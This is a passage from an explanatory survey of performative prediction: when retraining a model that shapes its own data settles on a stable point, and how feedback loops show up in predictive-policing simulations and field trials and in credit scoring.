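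Pausing retraining for a few rounds is more informative than continuing it. Once borrowers have finished reacting to the unchanged model, any further change in the default rate comes from outside, so the pause measures exogenous drift while it lasts. It does not measure the feedback strength, and the outside trend may change direction when retraining resumes.

### When retraining settles

In the example, retraining settles when b lies between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version, which uses three constants, for models with many parameters.

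- Feedback strength, ε, limits how far the data move when the model moves. They measure the distance between two data sets by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the cases in one to turn it into the other. The distribution map has strength ε if the distance between D(θ) and D(φ) is never more than ε times the distance between the models θ and φ.
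- Strong convexity, γ, sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of its lowest point. Any fixed data set then has a single best model, and every step away from it costs accuracy.
- Smoothness, β, sets a maximum for how much the slope of the loss can change when a case or the model changes by one unit.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and RRM converges to it from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1, as in the example.

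The proof compares two rounds of retraining. Let G(θ) be the model the lender gets by refitting to the data θ produced, and take any two starting models, θ and φ.

1. G(φ) is the best fit to φ's data, so the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero on those data.
2. On θ's data, the slope at G(φ) is usually not zero, but it cannot be large. The two data sets differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, and each unit of difference changes the slope by at most β, so the slope is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
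3. Strong convexity means that a model far from the best fit sits on a steep slope. On θ's data the best fit is G(θ), so the slope at G(φ) is at least γ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖.
4. Together, these give ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then leaves exactly one model unchanged, and repeated retraining converges to it.

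Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated risk minimization (RRM) can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is not met. In one of their counterexamples, the loss is linear in the model's parameter, which must lie between −1 and 1. Without curvature, the best fit is always at one end of the range, and a small shift in the data can move it to the other. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1, however weak the feedback is. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that no better rate than εβ/γ can be guaranteed for RRM, because it converges no faster on some problems.

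Another of Perdomo and colleagues' cases has no stable point. The model forecasts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and always 0 otherwise. A traffic service could meet something like this if forecasting a jam kept enough drivers away to prevent it. A forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 0, so retraining gives a forecast of 0. That produces an outcome of 1, so the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, each with the maximum squared error of 1. The performative optimum is a constant forecast of 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4. But a lender or traffic service that deployed it would record only zeros, so its next refit would change the forecast to 0.

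An operator can partly choose γ and β. Adding a penalty on large weights increases the curvature of the loss, so retraining can converge under stronger feedback, but the model fits the data less well. However, the operator does not know ε and, as the table above shows, cannot determine it from the retraining history.

Convergence can also be too slow to be practical. Removing 99% of the distance from the stable point takes 7 rounds if each round halves it, but 44 rounds if each round removes only a tenth. A lender that retrains once a year would need 44 years in the second case, and the economy would change in that time. The guarantee is also weaker when the lender has only a sample of the data. Perdomo and colleagues then require the feedback to be below half of γ/β, and the number of cases they require grows exponentially with the number of variables.

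### A model that its own data never contradict

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why the data cannot show whether a stable point is also the best model, and they compare stable points to echo chambers. A lender can easily check whether its model is stable by refitting it to current data. If the model doesn't change, no other model fits those data better, but the refit doesn't show how another model would perform on the data that model would produce.

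The 10-to-20 example shows how much this can matter. The error here is the average squared error over individual loans, with a default counted as 1 and a repayment as 0. The stable forecast of 20% has an error of 0.16. On the same loans, a forecast of 0% would have an error of 0.20, so refitting keeps the 20%. But if the lender deployed the 0% forecast, its interest rate would fall, only 10% of borrowers would default, and the error would be 0.10. The 0% forecast would have the lower error once deployed, even though it is wrong about the default rate, because it makes defaults rarer and so easier to predict.

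In this example, the performative risk is 0.10 plus 0.3 times the forecast, so a forecast of 0% is the performative optimum. Each round of retraining improves calibration, the match between the forecast and the average outcome, but raises the squared error on individual loans. A lender that tracked both might well blame the economy for the rising error.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between the performative optimum and any stable point is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. The two are therefore close when feedback is weak. In the lending example, however, the limit is 1, which is the whole range from 0% to 100%, so it rules nothing out. Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that the two points can be far apart even for simple distribution maps.

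The performative optimum is not necessarily good for the people it describes either. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on a feature and on the forecast. Suppose the chance without feedback is 70% for one type of coin and 30% for the other, and the feedback strength is 0.2. The stable model forecasts 75% and 25%, and both forecasts are correct. The optimum forecasts 83% and 17%, but the real chances become 77% and 23%. Its exaggerated forecasts move the real chances further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. If heads meant default, the lender would lower its average error by making the worse-off group default more often.

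Finding the optimum is harder than finding a stable point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report two conditions from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) under which the performative risk has a single valley, so a search by small changes leads to the lowest point. First, deploying an average of two models must produce data that are no harder to predict than a mixture of the data the two produce separately. Second, feedback must stay below γ/(2β), half the strength that retraining can tolerate. The search also requires deploying a series of models to see what each one does, whereas retraining needs only the data the lender already has.

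### A simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on a simulated lender. They took 18,357 people from a public credit data set, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and scaled each of the ten features to a standard deviation of one. The lender predicts default with logistic regression, and a penalty on large weights makes the loss strongly convex.

Applicants could change three of the ten features: the share of their credit limit they use, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. Each applicant makes the change that minimizes their forecast risk plus a penalty proportional to the square of the change. The best response is to shift each of the three features by ε times the model's weight on it. These changes don't affect whether applicants default, so they are all gaming.

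Retraining settled within a few rounds when feedback was weak but never settled when it was strong. The researchers also ran a two-feature version to plot the performative risk as a surface. There, retraining settled near the performative optimum when feedback was weak and jumped back and forth across the surface when it was strong.

The theorem's condition is stricter than these results require. Of the feedback strengths the researchers tried for RRM, only 0.01 was below γ/β. They also tested a gentler form of retraining that takes one small step per round instead of fully refitting the model. None of their settings met the condition for this version, yet it still converged when feedback was weak. If an operator's feedback exceeds the limit, the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge, but it still might.

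The simulation also includes very high strengths. In one run, ε is 80, so a weight of 0.1 would make every applicant move that feature by eight standard deviations, which real applicants could not do.

In this design, all applicants face the same weights and costs, so gaming shifts each feature by the same amount for everyone. Everyone's log-odds score in the logistic regression therefore also shifts by the same amount, and the deployed model ranks applicants exactly as before. Its AUC would not change, so monitoring AUC would not detect the gaming, even though the model's forecasts of default would be too low. In reality, some applicants know how to game a score and others do not, which would change the ranking too.

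The researchers chose how applicants respond, so the simulation shows what retraining does under feedback of a given strength, not how strong feedback is in credit. Nobody seems to have measured a distribution map in the field. In a 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has done so by deploying a series of real models. Such data would cover only the models actually deployed, they write, and collecting them could be expensive or unethical. They consider RRM a workable way to find a stable point only where samples are easy to obtain, which in practice means in a simulation. Lenders retrain anyway, but few will complete enough rounds under constant conditions to see where the process ends.

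### Both kinds of drift at once

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, drop the assumption that all drift is self-induced. In their model, published in June 2026, the data in round t are a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − sₜ) · D(θ) + sₜ · Pₜ.

Here sₜ is the exogenous share, between 0 and 1, and Pₜ is a distribution that changes over time but does not depend on the deployed model. For example, sₜ would be 0.3 if 70% of the lender's applicants react to its score and 30% have never heard of it. The first group may change from year to year only in response to the score, and the second only for unrelated reasons. With sₜ = 0, the setup reduces to that of Perdomo and colleagues. With sₜ = 1, all drift is exogenous.

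The stable point now moves, because Pₜ does. Lee and Zrnic therefore ask whether retraining can keep up with it. They show that each refit multiplies the distance from the current stable point by at most (1 − sₜ)εβ/γ. Only the part of the data that reacts to the model can push the next refit off course, so a large exogenous share makes retraining steadier. The condition for their guarantee relaxes to

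ε < γ / ((1 − s)β),

where s is the smallest exogenous share in any round. If at least 30% of cases never react, retraining tolerates feedback 1.43 times as strong as before, and if 90% never react, ten times as strong.

In the one-number example, retraining diverged with a feedback strength of 1.2. If 30% of borrowers instead ignore the forecast and always default at a rate of 10 per hundred, the overall rate is 10 + 0.84 × forecast, and retraining converges. But it converges to 62.5 defaults per hundred, so convergence doesn't guarantee a low default rate.

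Lee and Zrnic measure the cost of chasing a moving target as regret. In each round, they compare the loss of the deployed model with the loss of that round's stable model, each on the data it would produce, and they add up the differences. Let k be (1 − s)εβ/γ, the worst factor by which a refit shrinks the distance, and let L be the fastest rate at which a model's performative risk changes with its parameters. Then

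regret ≤ L/(1 − k) × (starting distance + total distance the stable point moves).

If outside conditions don't change, the stable point doesn't move, and total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds the lender runs. If conditions drift slowly, total regret grows slowly. If they jump unpredictably, each refit is based on conditions that have since changed, and total regret can grow in every round.

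They also limit how far the stable point can move from one round to the next. When the exogenous share is constant, the limit is proportional to that share times the change in Pₜ, divided by 1 − k. In the example with 30% of borrowers unaffected, k is 0.84. If the default rate in that group rises by one point, the overall rate at any given forecast rises by 0.3 points, but the stable forecast rises by almost 1.9 points.

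Feedback magnifies outside shocks twice, once when the stable point moves and again when retraining lags behind it. Each magnification can be as large as 1/(1 − k), so the combined factor can reach 4 if k is 0.5 and 100 if k is 0.9. Reducing feedback, for example by letting forecasts affect interest rates less, also makes retraining more robust to recessions. More frequent retraining shortens the lag only if borrowers react and then repay or default quickly enough to supply new data.

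Lee and Zrnic tested the theory on data about 30,000 credit card clients, including some features that a client could change. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the features of a sample and let simulated clients shift the changeable features in the direction the model rewards. A second group of clients, the exogenous part, did not react. The researchers either redrew that group's average features at random in each round or drew them once and kept them fixed. They also varied how quickly the group's share of the data declined.

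When the unresponsive group kept changing, retraining did better if the group's share fell quickly. When the group stayed constant, the opposite held, and regret was lowest when all the data came from unresponsive clients. A large exogenous group therefore helps retraining only when the group is stable.

Lee and Zrnic take the mixture of exogenous and self-induced drift as given. Their theorems use the exogenous share, the feedback strength and the movement of the outside distribution, but their method estimates none of these. A lender couldn't infer them from its average default rates either. A feedback strength of 1.2 with 30% of borrowers unaffected gives the same overall rates as a strength of 0.84 with nobody unaffected, provided the unaffected group defaults at a constant 10 per hundred. An operator can use the bound to work out the consequences of a given mixture, but it needs other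 evidence to tell which mixture it has.

The mixture is also narrow because it assumes that some cases react to the model and others come from outside, with no interaction between the two. For example, a recession that makes the same surcharge harder to pay changes how people react to it, and the formula has no term for that. Lee and Zrnic suggest that their definitions of regret would extend to such cases, but they have not proved that their guarantees hold there.

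Regret is also a limited target because a lender with no regret has only matched a series of stable models, which may not be the best available. The 20% forecast above was stable but did worse than a forecast of zero. For regret measured against the performative optimum, Lee and Zrnic use a different method. The lender splits its population in half, deploys a slightly different model to each half at the same time, and uses the difference in loss to decide which way to adjust the model.

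### Reusing older data

Many lenders retrain on several years of loans rather than just the latest, which is not RRM in the strict sense. Khorsandi and colleagues show that this practice leaves the stable points unchanged but can affect whether and how fast retraining reaches them. When a refit gives equal weight to data from the last two models, they prove convergence for feedback up to about 1.155 times the usual limit, a gain they describe as modest. This result assumes that feedback is measured by how much the data change when the model's predictions change, rather than its parameters. Under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, they show that no weighting of past data can guarantee that the distance to a stable point shrinks by more than a factor of εβ/(2γ) per round.

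They also ran a credit simulation in which rejected applicants replace some of their features with values drawn from the population. They measured instability by how much a model's loss changes when its own deployment changes the data. Using two rounds of data instead of one cut instability almost in half, especially in the early rounds. Longer histories reduced it further, but by less and less, while computing time and memory grew in proportion to the length of the history.

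In the one-number example, the effect of averaging rounds depends on the type of loop. Suppose the lender offers relief when it expects defaults, so that the default rate is 40 minus 1.2 times the forecast, with a minimum of zero. Ordinary retraining then alternates between forecasts of 40 and 0 forever, although a forecast of about 18 would be stable. If the lender instead averages the default rates from the last two rounds, its forecasts run 40, 20, 8, 23.2, 21.3, 13.3, 19.2 and converge to about 18. In the self-fulfilling case with b = 0.5, averaging slows convergence to 20, and the fourth forecast is 17.0 instead of 18.75.

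Older data also do more harm when outside conditions are changing. If the economy adds one default per hundred loans each round, the forecast trails the outcome by 2 defaults per hundred with ordinary retraining, and by 3 if the lender averages two rounds. A long history therefore steadies a model that overreacts to its own effects but delays one that needs to follow the economy, so a lender has to know which kind of drift it faces before choosing how much history to use.

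## Predictive policing: simulated feedback loops and field trials

The police learn about a crime only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it, whereas a lender learns whether each of its borrowers repaid. When a police force acts on crime forecasts, they influence where its officers are, so recorded crime can drift because of the model even if the amount of crime stays the same.

### From crime records to patrol maps

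Some systems forecast which people will commit crimes, but most of the research on feedback concerns systems that forecast places. The best known of these is PredPol, later called Geolitica. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method behind it. They divide a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and estimate the crime rate in box n at time t as

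λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the past crimes in the box and tᵢ is the time of each. The background rate μₙ reflects how much crime the box had over the past year. Each recent crime also raises the rate for a while. This extra risk fades at speed ω, and each crime leads to θ further crimes on average. The formula comes from seismology, where an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Every morning the software updates its estimates and marks the 20 boxes with the highest rates on a map, and officers patrol these boxes when they have time.

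The software uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an objection to the comparison with earthquakes: "you have seismographs everywhere", so no earthquake goes unrecorded, whereas police officers are only in some places.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol. The mix depends on the type of crime. Burglary victims will often call the police wherever the patrols are, but someone who buys drugs has no reason to. For reported crimes in general, about 80% of reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*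 (2024).

Patrols can increase recorded crime where the forecast sends them, because officers find more of it there, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. They can also reduce it by deterring burglars, which makes the forecast self-defeating. Both effects can occur in the same box and partly cancel out.

### Two areas, one officer and an urn

Ensign and colleagues study the self-fulfilling case using a model that omits deterrence. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B.

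1. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the area of that colour, so patrols are proportional to past counts.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The drawn ball goes back either way.

The aim is to patrol each area in proportion to its share of the crime.

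If both areas have the same crime rate, patrols should split evenly. In the model, the long-run split is instead a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones, area A keeps getting about 60% of the patrols. The officer then discovers about 60% of the crimes there, so the new data match the forecast and, on average, leave the split unchanged. The same is true of any other split.

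Ensign and colleagues prove that, in their urn model, if two areas have different crime rates, the one with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 52% of the patrols but ends up with 100%. Visits to B add balls to the urn slightly more often than visits to A, and each ball added for B makes further visits there more likely.

This shift can take a very long time, though. If both areas start with 100 recorded crimes, B gets 60% of the patrols only after roughly 14,000 further discoveries. The shift is faster if the system discards old records, because each new discovery then changes the split more.

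Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn on data from Oakland, California. They chose the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379, and a random area with 7. From survey data, they estimated drug use in the three areas at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day, respectively. The area with the most recorded incidents had 87 times as many as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. They removed each ball with a probability of 1% per round, to imitate a system with limited memory, and ran the model 1,000 times, simulating 1,000 days in each run.

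| Busiest area compared with | Patrol share that matches drug use | Long-run share, discoveries only | Long-run share, discoveries and reports equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest area | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
| Random area | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

The last column follows from their analysis of an urn that also receives reported incidents. Let d be the rate at which an officer discovers crimes in an area, r the rate at which residents report them, and w_d and w_r the weights of the two kinds of incident, which add up to 1. The long-run share x of patrols in A is the value at which A's share of new entries equals its share of old ones:

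x = (w_d·d_A·x + w_r·r_A) / (w_d·[d_A·x + d_B·(1 − x)] + w_r·[r_A + r_B]).

Reports arrive from both areas every day, so neither can disappear from the data. The remaining error grows with the weight on discoveries and with the difference between the areas. If discoveries had a tenth of the weight, the share in the first row would be 57.0%, which is almost right. In the urn model, the loop is therefore weak for burglary, where most records begin with a victim's call. This holds only if residents in both areas report the same proportion of crimes, as Ensign and colleagues assume.

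### Correcting the inputs

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the data that goes into the forecasting software without changing the software itself. After each discovery, they draw another ball from the urn and add a ball for the discovery only if the drawn ball is the other colour. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the police keep a discovery from A with probability 10% and one from B with probability 90%. Since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9, the extra patrols in A no longer inflate its count, and the urn converges to the true ratio of crime rates. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to groups they sampled more heavily.

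Reported incidents don't need this filter, but the police must count reports from the unvisited area at full weight, because officers could not discover incidents there that day.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the PredPol model itself on the Oakland data 300 times, each for a simulated year, retraining it daily on the last 180 days. Its patrol shares swung widely and did not settle at the correct value, even when the data included many reported incidents. With the correction, they still fluctuated a lot, but around the correct value.

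With a 90/10 patrol split and equal crime rates, the correction discards 82% of discoveries. It also requires random patrol allocation. The simulation assigns the officer at random, with a known, nonzero probability of visiting each area. A force that always patrols the 20 highest boxes gives all the others a probability of zero, and weighting cannot recover the missing discoveries. Records of deterministic lending decisions have the same gap. Ensign and colleagues add that the correction may fail if discoveries and reports do not track true crime rates.

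### Simulations on city records

The Oakland data come from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compares police records with a measure of crime that did not come from the police. Lum and Isaac chose drug use because a national health survey asks about it. They applied the survey's rates to a synthetic population with Oakland's demographics to estimate the number of drug users in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly uniform, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

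Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have marked each place for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. The simulated patrols did not affect the data, so this result involves no feedback. It shows that a forecast reproduces an imbalance already in the records.

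To study feedback, they assumed that officers find 20% more crime in every place they target, and added these extra crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm increasingly predicted that crime was concentrated in the targeted places. This feedback loop depends on the 20% increase, which was not measured. It is also milder than the urn's loop, because a place targeted every day ends up with at most 1.2 times its original record.

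Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the Oakland incidents concerned possession, not sale. The comparison between police records and drug use depends on the residence assumption, but the feedback result does not.

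*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with ordinary hot-spot policing, which a police force would otherwise use. The simulation replayed recorded crimes in Baltimore over 300 days from January 2019. It allocated 40 or 400 officers using either PredPol or a simple density map of past crimes, which represented hot-spot policing. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so k officers detected it with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. In half of the settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes. Detected and reported crimes went into the next day's data.

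Patrols were more concentrated on the last day than on the first under both PredPol and the density maps. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings, but its bias grew faster. In some settings the patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, contrary to the Oakland result. So the feedback loop does not need sophisticated software, and its direction depends on the city's records. Because the simulations replayed real crimes, the patrols may also have moved because crime did. Separating these two causes would require a second run with the same crimes, in which detections are never added to the data.

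### Field trials in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm with real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and a crime analyst independently marked 20 boxes per shift, and a random number determined which map officers received. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles over 510 days. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board.

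The design also produced forecasts that nobody acted on. In the Southwest division, 4.7% of crimes fell in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had the analyst's map, compared with 3.9% on days when officers patrolled the algorithm's boxes. Mohler and colleagues expected such a decline, because patrols should prevent some of the crimes in the boxes. That would be a self-defeating loop, but the difference is 46 crimes against 38, out of nearly a thousand each, which chance could easily produce. On days when officers had the analyst's map, the analyst's boxes contained only 2.1% of crimes, so the algorithm was clearly the better forecaster.

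The algorithm's effect on crime is less certain. Mohler and colleagues regressed daily crime on the minutes officers spent in the algorithm's boxes and report a reduction of 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week, at average patrol levels. The decline for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant. However, patrol time was not randomized. Officers patrolled boxes when other work allowed, so a day with a lot of crime could leave them less time, and more patrol would then go with less crime even if patrols had no effect.

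The trial randomly assigned days to the algorithm's map or the analyst's, and crime differed little between the two. Foothill recorded 346 of the targeted crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. The 7.4% reduction comes from a regression that compares patrols in the algorithm's boxes with an estimate of crime without those patrols. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, wrongly describes it as a reduction compared with analysts' patrols.

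In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) concede that the trial is too imprecise to show a larger drop under the algorithm. They tested whether the algorithm changed who was arrested. Across whole divisions, the ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. Within the boxes, arrests nearly doubled on algorithm days, from 33 to 61 in Foothill, 34 to 57 in North Hollywood and 102 to 208 in Southwest. In Southwest's boxes, Black people made up 70% of those arrested on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. The differences in ethnic mix within the boxes were not statistically significant, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

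They attribute the extra arrests to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same on days with and without the algorithm in two divisions, and lower with the algorithm in Foothill, at 8.5% against 14.9%. But if patrols led officers to discover more crimes and make more arrests, the ratio might not change. The stable ratio could therefore reflect either more crime in those boxes or more detection.

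### Why the trial does not refute the simulations

The trial and the Oakland study looked at different kinds of crime, although the trial is often cited against the Oakland result. A PredPol representative told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that the company does not forecast drug crime because officers may enforce drug laws selectively. The Los Angeles software used burglaries and vehicle crimes, which mostly reach the police through victims. The additional arrests in the boxes covered all types of offence, so most would not have entered its data. Had the department trained the software on arrests, the doubling would have fed into the next forecasts. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted if such a system moves to arrests or discretionary crimes.

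The trial also had little chance of detecting a slow feedback loop. It ran for five to eight months in each division and randomly assigned one of the two maps to each day. The algorithm's data included crimes recorded on analyst days, and the analysts worked from the same police records. Any gradual distortion of those records would therefore have affected both kinds of day and largely cancelled out in the comparison. The trial measured a map's effect on the day it was used, whereas the simulations track how patrols change the data over many months.

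In the trial, an average of 97% of the algorithm's boxes in Southwest came back the next day and 62% were still there 30 days later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. This persistence is consistent with a feedback loop, but equally consistent with ordinary crime patterns, because a model that averages over a year of crimes would return to the same places even if patrols had no influence on the records.

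The studies also measured bias differently. Lum and Isaac compared simulated patrols with estimated drug use, while Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests under the algorithm with arrests under an analyst. If the algorithm and the analyst both send too many officers to the same neighbourhoods, only the first comparison will reveal it. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot show whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

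### Telling more crime from more detection

Suppose an area records 50 crimes in a month, 40 from residents' calls and 10 that officers discovered during 100 hours of patrol. The next month it records 60. If patrols doubled to 200 hours, calls stayed at 40 and discoveries rose to 20, the extra patrols explain the increase. If patrol hours stayed at 100 while calls rose to 48 and discoveries to 12, crime has probably risen by a fifth. The total is 60 in both cases, so the operator needs to store the two kinds of incident separately and log patrol hours to tell them apart.

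Discoveries per patrol hour are also an unreliable measure of crime, because each added patrol detects fewer additional crimes. Under the Baltimore study's detection rule, one officer detects 50% of a neighbourhood's crimes and two detect 75%, so the second officer adds half as much as the first. Discoveries per officer would therefore fall as officers were added, even if crime stayed constant. If patrols also deter crime, the operator cannot tell from these figures how much of the fall is due to deterrence and how much to diminishing returns.

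Whether residents call the police depends on how much they trust them, though not directly on where officers go. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by Akpinar and others that used survey data from Bogotá on how often victims in each district report crimes. The simulated forecasts marked fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever the actual crime rate. The simulation included no patrols, so unequal reporting alone caused this.

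Policing can also change how often people report crime. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which models Bolivia, assumes that reports become more likely as trust in institutions rises. A reform that improves trust can then increase recorded crime while the number of victims stays the same. If patrols raise or lower trust, calls to the police become part of the feedback loop.

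Victim surveys ask a sample of people what happened to them, whether or not they told the police. Lum and Isaac point out that the US National Crime Victimization Survey gives national estimates and cannot measure bias in one neighbourhood's records. Semsar and colleagues faced the same limit. Their 40% reporting rate is a national average weighted by Baltimore's mix of crimes. They applied it equally to every neighbourhood, which removes the differences in reporting between neighbourhoods that mattered in the Bogotá simulation. Crimes without a direct victim, such as drug possession, need another source. The Oakland study used a health survey, but some users conceal their drug use, and the survey records who uses drugs but not where they use them.

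Some researchers look within the police data for areas with suspicious reporting patterns. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares an area's pattern with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern is a reason to investigate but, according to the paper, not an estimate of missing crime. If all the similar areas underreport, none will stand out.

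No single source can show whether a rise in recorded crime is real or caused by the model, but the sources err in different ways. If calls to police, discoveries per patrol hour and crime reported in a local survey all rise together, a real increase in crime is the most plausible explanation. If only discoveries rise, and only where patrols increased, the model's influence is the better explanation.

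### Where such systems stand in 2026

*What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, describes the results of predictive policing as mixed and treats the more transparent place-based systems as an extension of hot-spot policing. Police interest has moved towards other uses of AI. Watford's *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (2026) reports that US departments increasingly use it to draft reports and analyse evidence. Britain launched a national centre for AI in policing in June 2026 with £75 million in funding over three years, according to *Камеры, алгоритмы и полиция*, a Ukrainian news report by 24 Канал.

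Crime forecasting continues. The same report describes a pilot to forecast crime and plan patrols, which the University of South Florida and the Sarasota police began in February 2026. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, lists predictive analytics among the tools available to police.

Some current systems also rely on the kind of data that creates feedback loops in the urn model. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example and notes that a stop and search can itself uncover the offence that goes into the data. Techdirt's *predictive policing* coverage in September 2026, drawing on reporting by 404 Media, describes US Border Patrol units that analyse people's financial activity and pass names to local police, who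 then stop those people's cars. If what officers find in those stops goes back into the analysis, the units will have no outcomes for drivers the police didn't stop.

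## Credit scoring: evidence from lenders' records and field experiments

Lenders have much more complete outcome records than the police, so it should be easier to detect a model changing its own data in credit. But loan records cover only the people the lender accepted, at the price it set, and some of those people had worked out what the lender looked for.

### The price of a loan

A borrower who takes out $10,000 over three years pays about $332 a month at 12% interest and about $372 at 20%, so a forecast that moves the borrower to the higher rate adds about $40 a month. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite Manso's 2013 work on the feedback effects of credit ratings as a source on how such surcharges affect default.

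The feedback strength is the product of two numbers: how far the rate rises with the forecast, and how far defaults rise with the rate. The lender can calculate the former. Suppose it makes one-year loans, pays 5% for its own funds, recovers nothing from defaulters and wants to break even. With a forecast default rate p, it needs a rate r such that

(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.05.

A lender that forecasts 10% default needs to charge 16.7% interest, and one that forecasts 11% needs to charge 18.0%, so each extra point of forecast default adds about 1.3 points of interest. If each point of interest caused another 0.2 defaults per hundred loans (an invented figure), the feedback strength would be 1.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, and an outside shock to defaults would end up 1.35 times its original size once retraining settled. At these rates, retraining would fail to settle only if each point of interest caused more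 than about 0.77 extra defaults per hundred loans. A lender that recovers part of its money from defaulters needs to add less interest for each point of forecast default, so its feedback is weaker.

It is much harder to measure how much a higher interest rate raises defaults, partly because the rate also changes who takes the loan. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a 4% risk of default and half have a 12% risk, for an average of 8%. If the lender raises its rate and half of the safer applicants borrow elsewhere, the average among those who remain is 9.3%, although nobody's own risk has changed. This effect and the effect of higher monthly payments are both self-induced drift, but a lender that wants to know whether a rate cut would help its existing customers needs to measure the effect of the payments alone. It could quote everyone the same rate and then unexpectedly lower it for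 a random half of those who accept. Both halves had already agreed to the higher rate, so any difference in defaults would come from the payments.

Loan records alone are a poor guide to whether higher interest rates cause defaults. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studied American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit histories. Borrowers with lower interest rates defaulted less within two years, even after the model accounted for credit score, type of loan and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the house's price). Higher rates could produce this pattern by causing defaults, but loan officers may also have offered lower rates to borrowers who impressed them in person.

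In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only about 3% of the variation in interest rates, which left plenty of room for the loan officer's judgement. By 2006 they explained almost 50%. Full automation would remove that judgement but bring back the problem of deterministic models, because borrowers with the same file would all pay the same rate.

### What mortgage lenders stopped checking

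The same study is mainly about how lenders changed their behaviour. Rajan and colleagues distinguish hard information that anyone can verify, such as a credit score, from soft information, such as a loan officer's impression that the applicant may soon lose his job. Soft information takes time to collect, but a lender that keeps its loans will collect it when the hard information is inconclusive, because the lender bears the loss if the borrower defaults.

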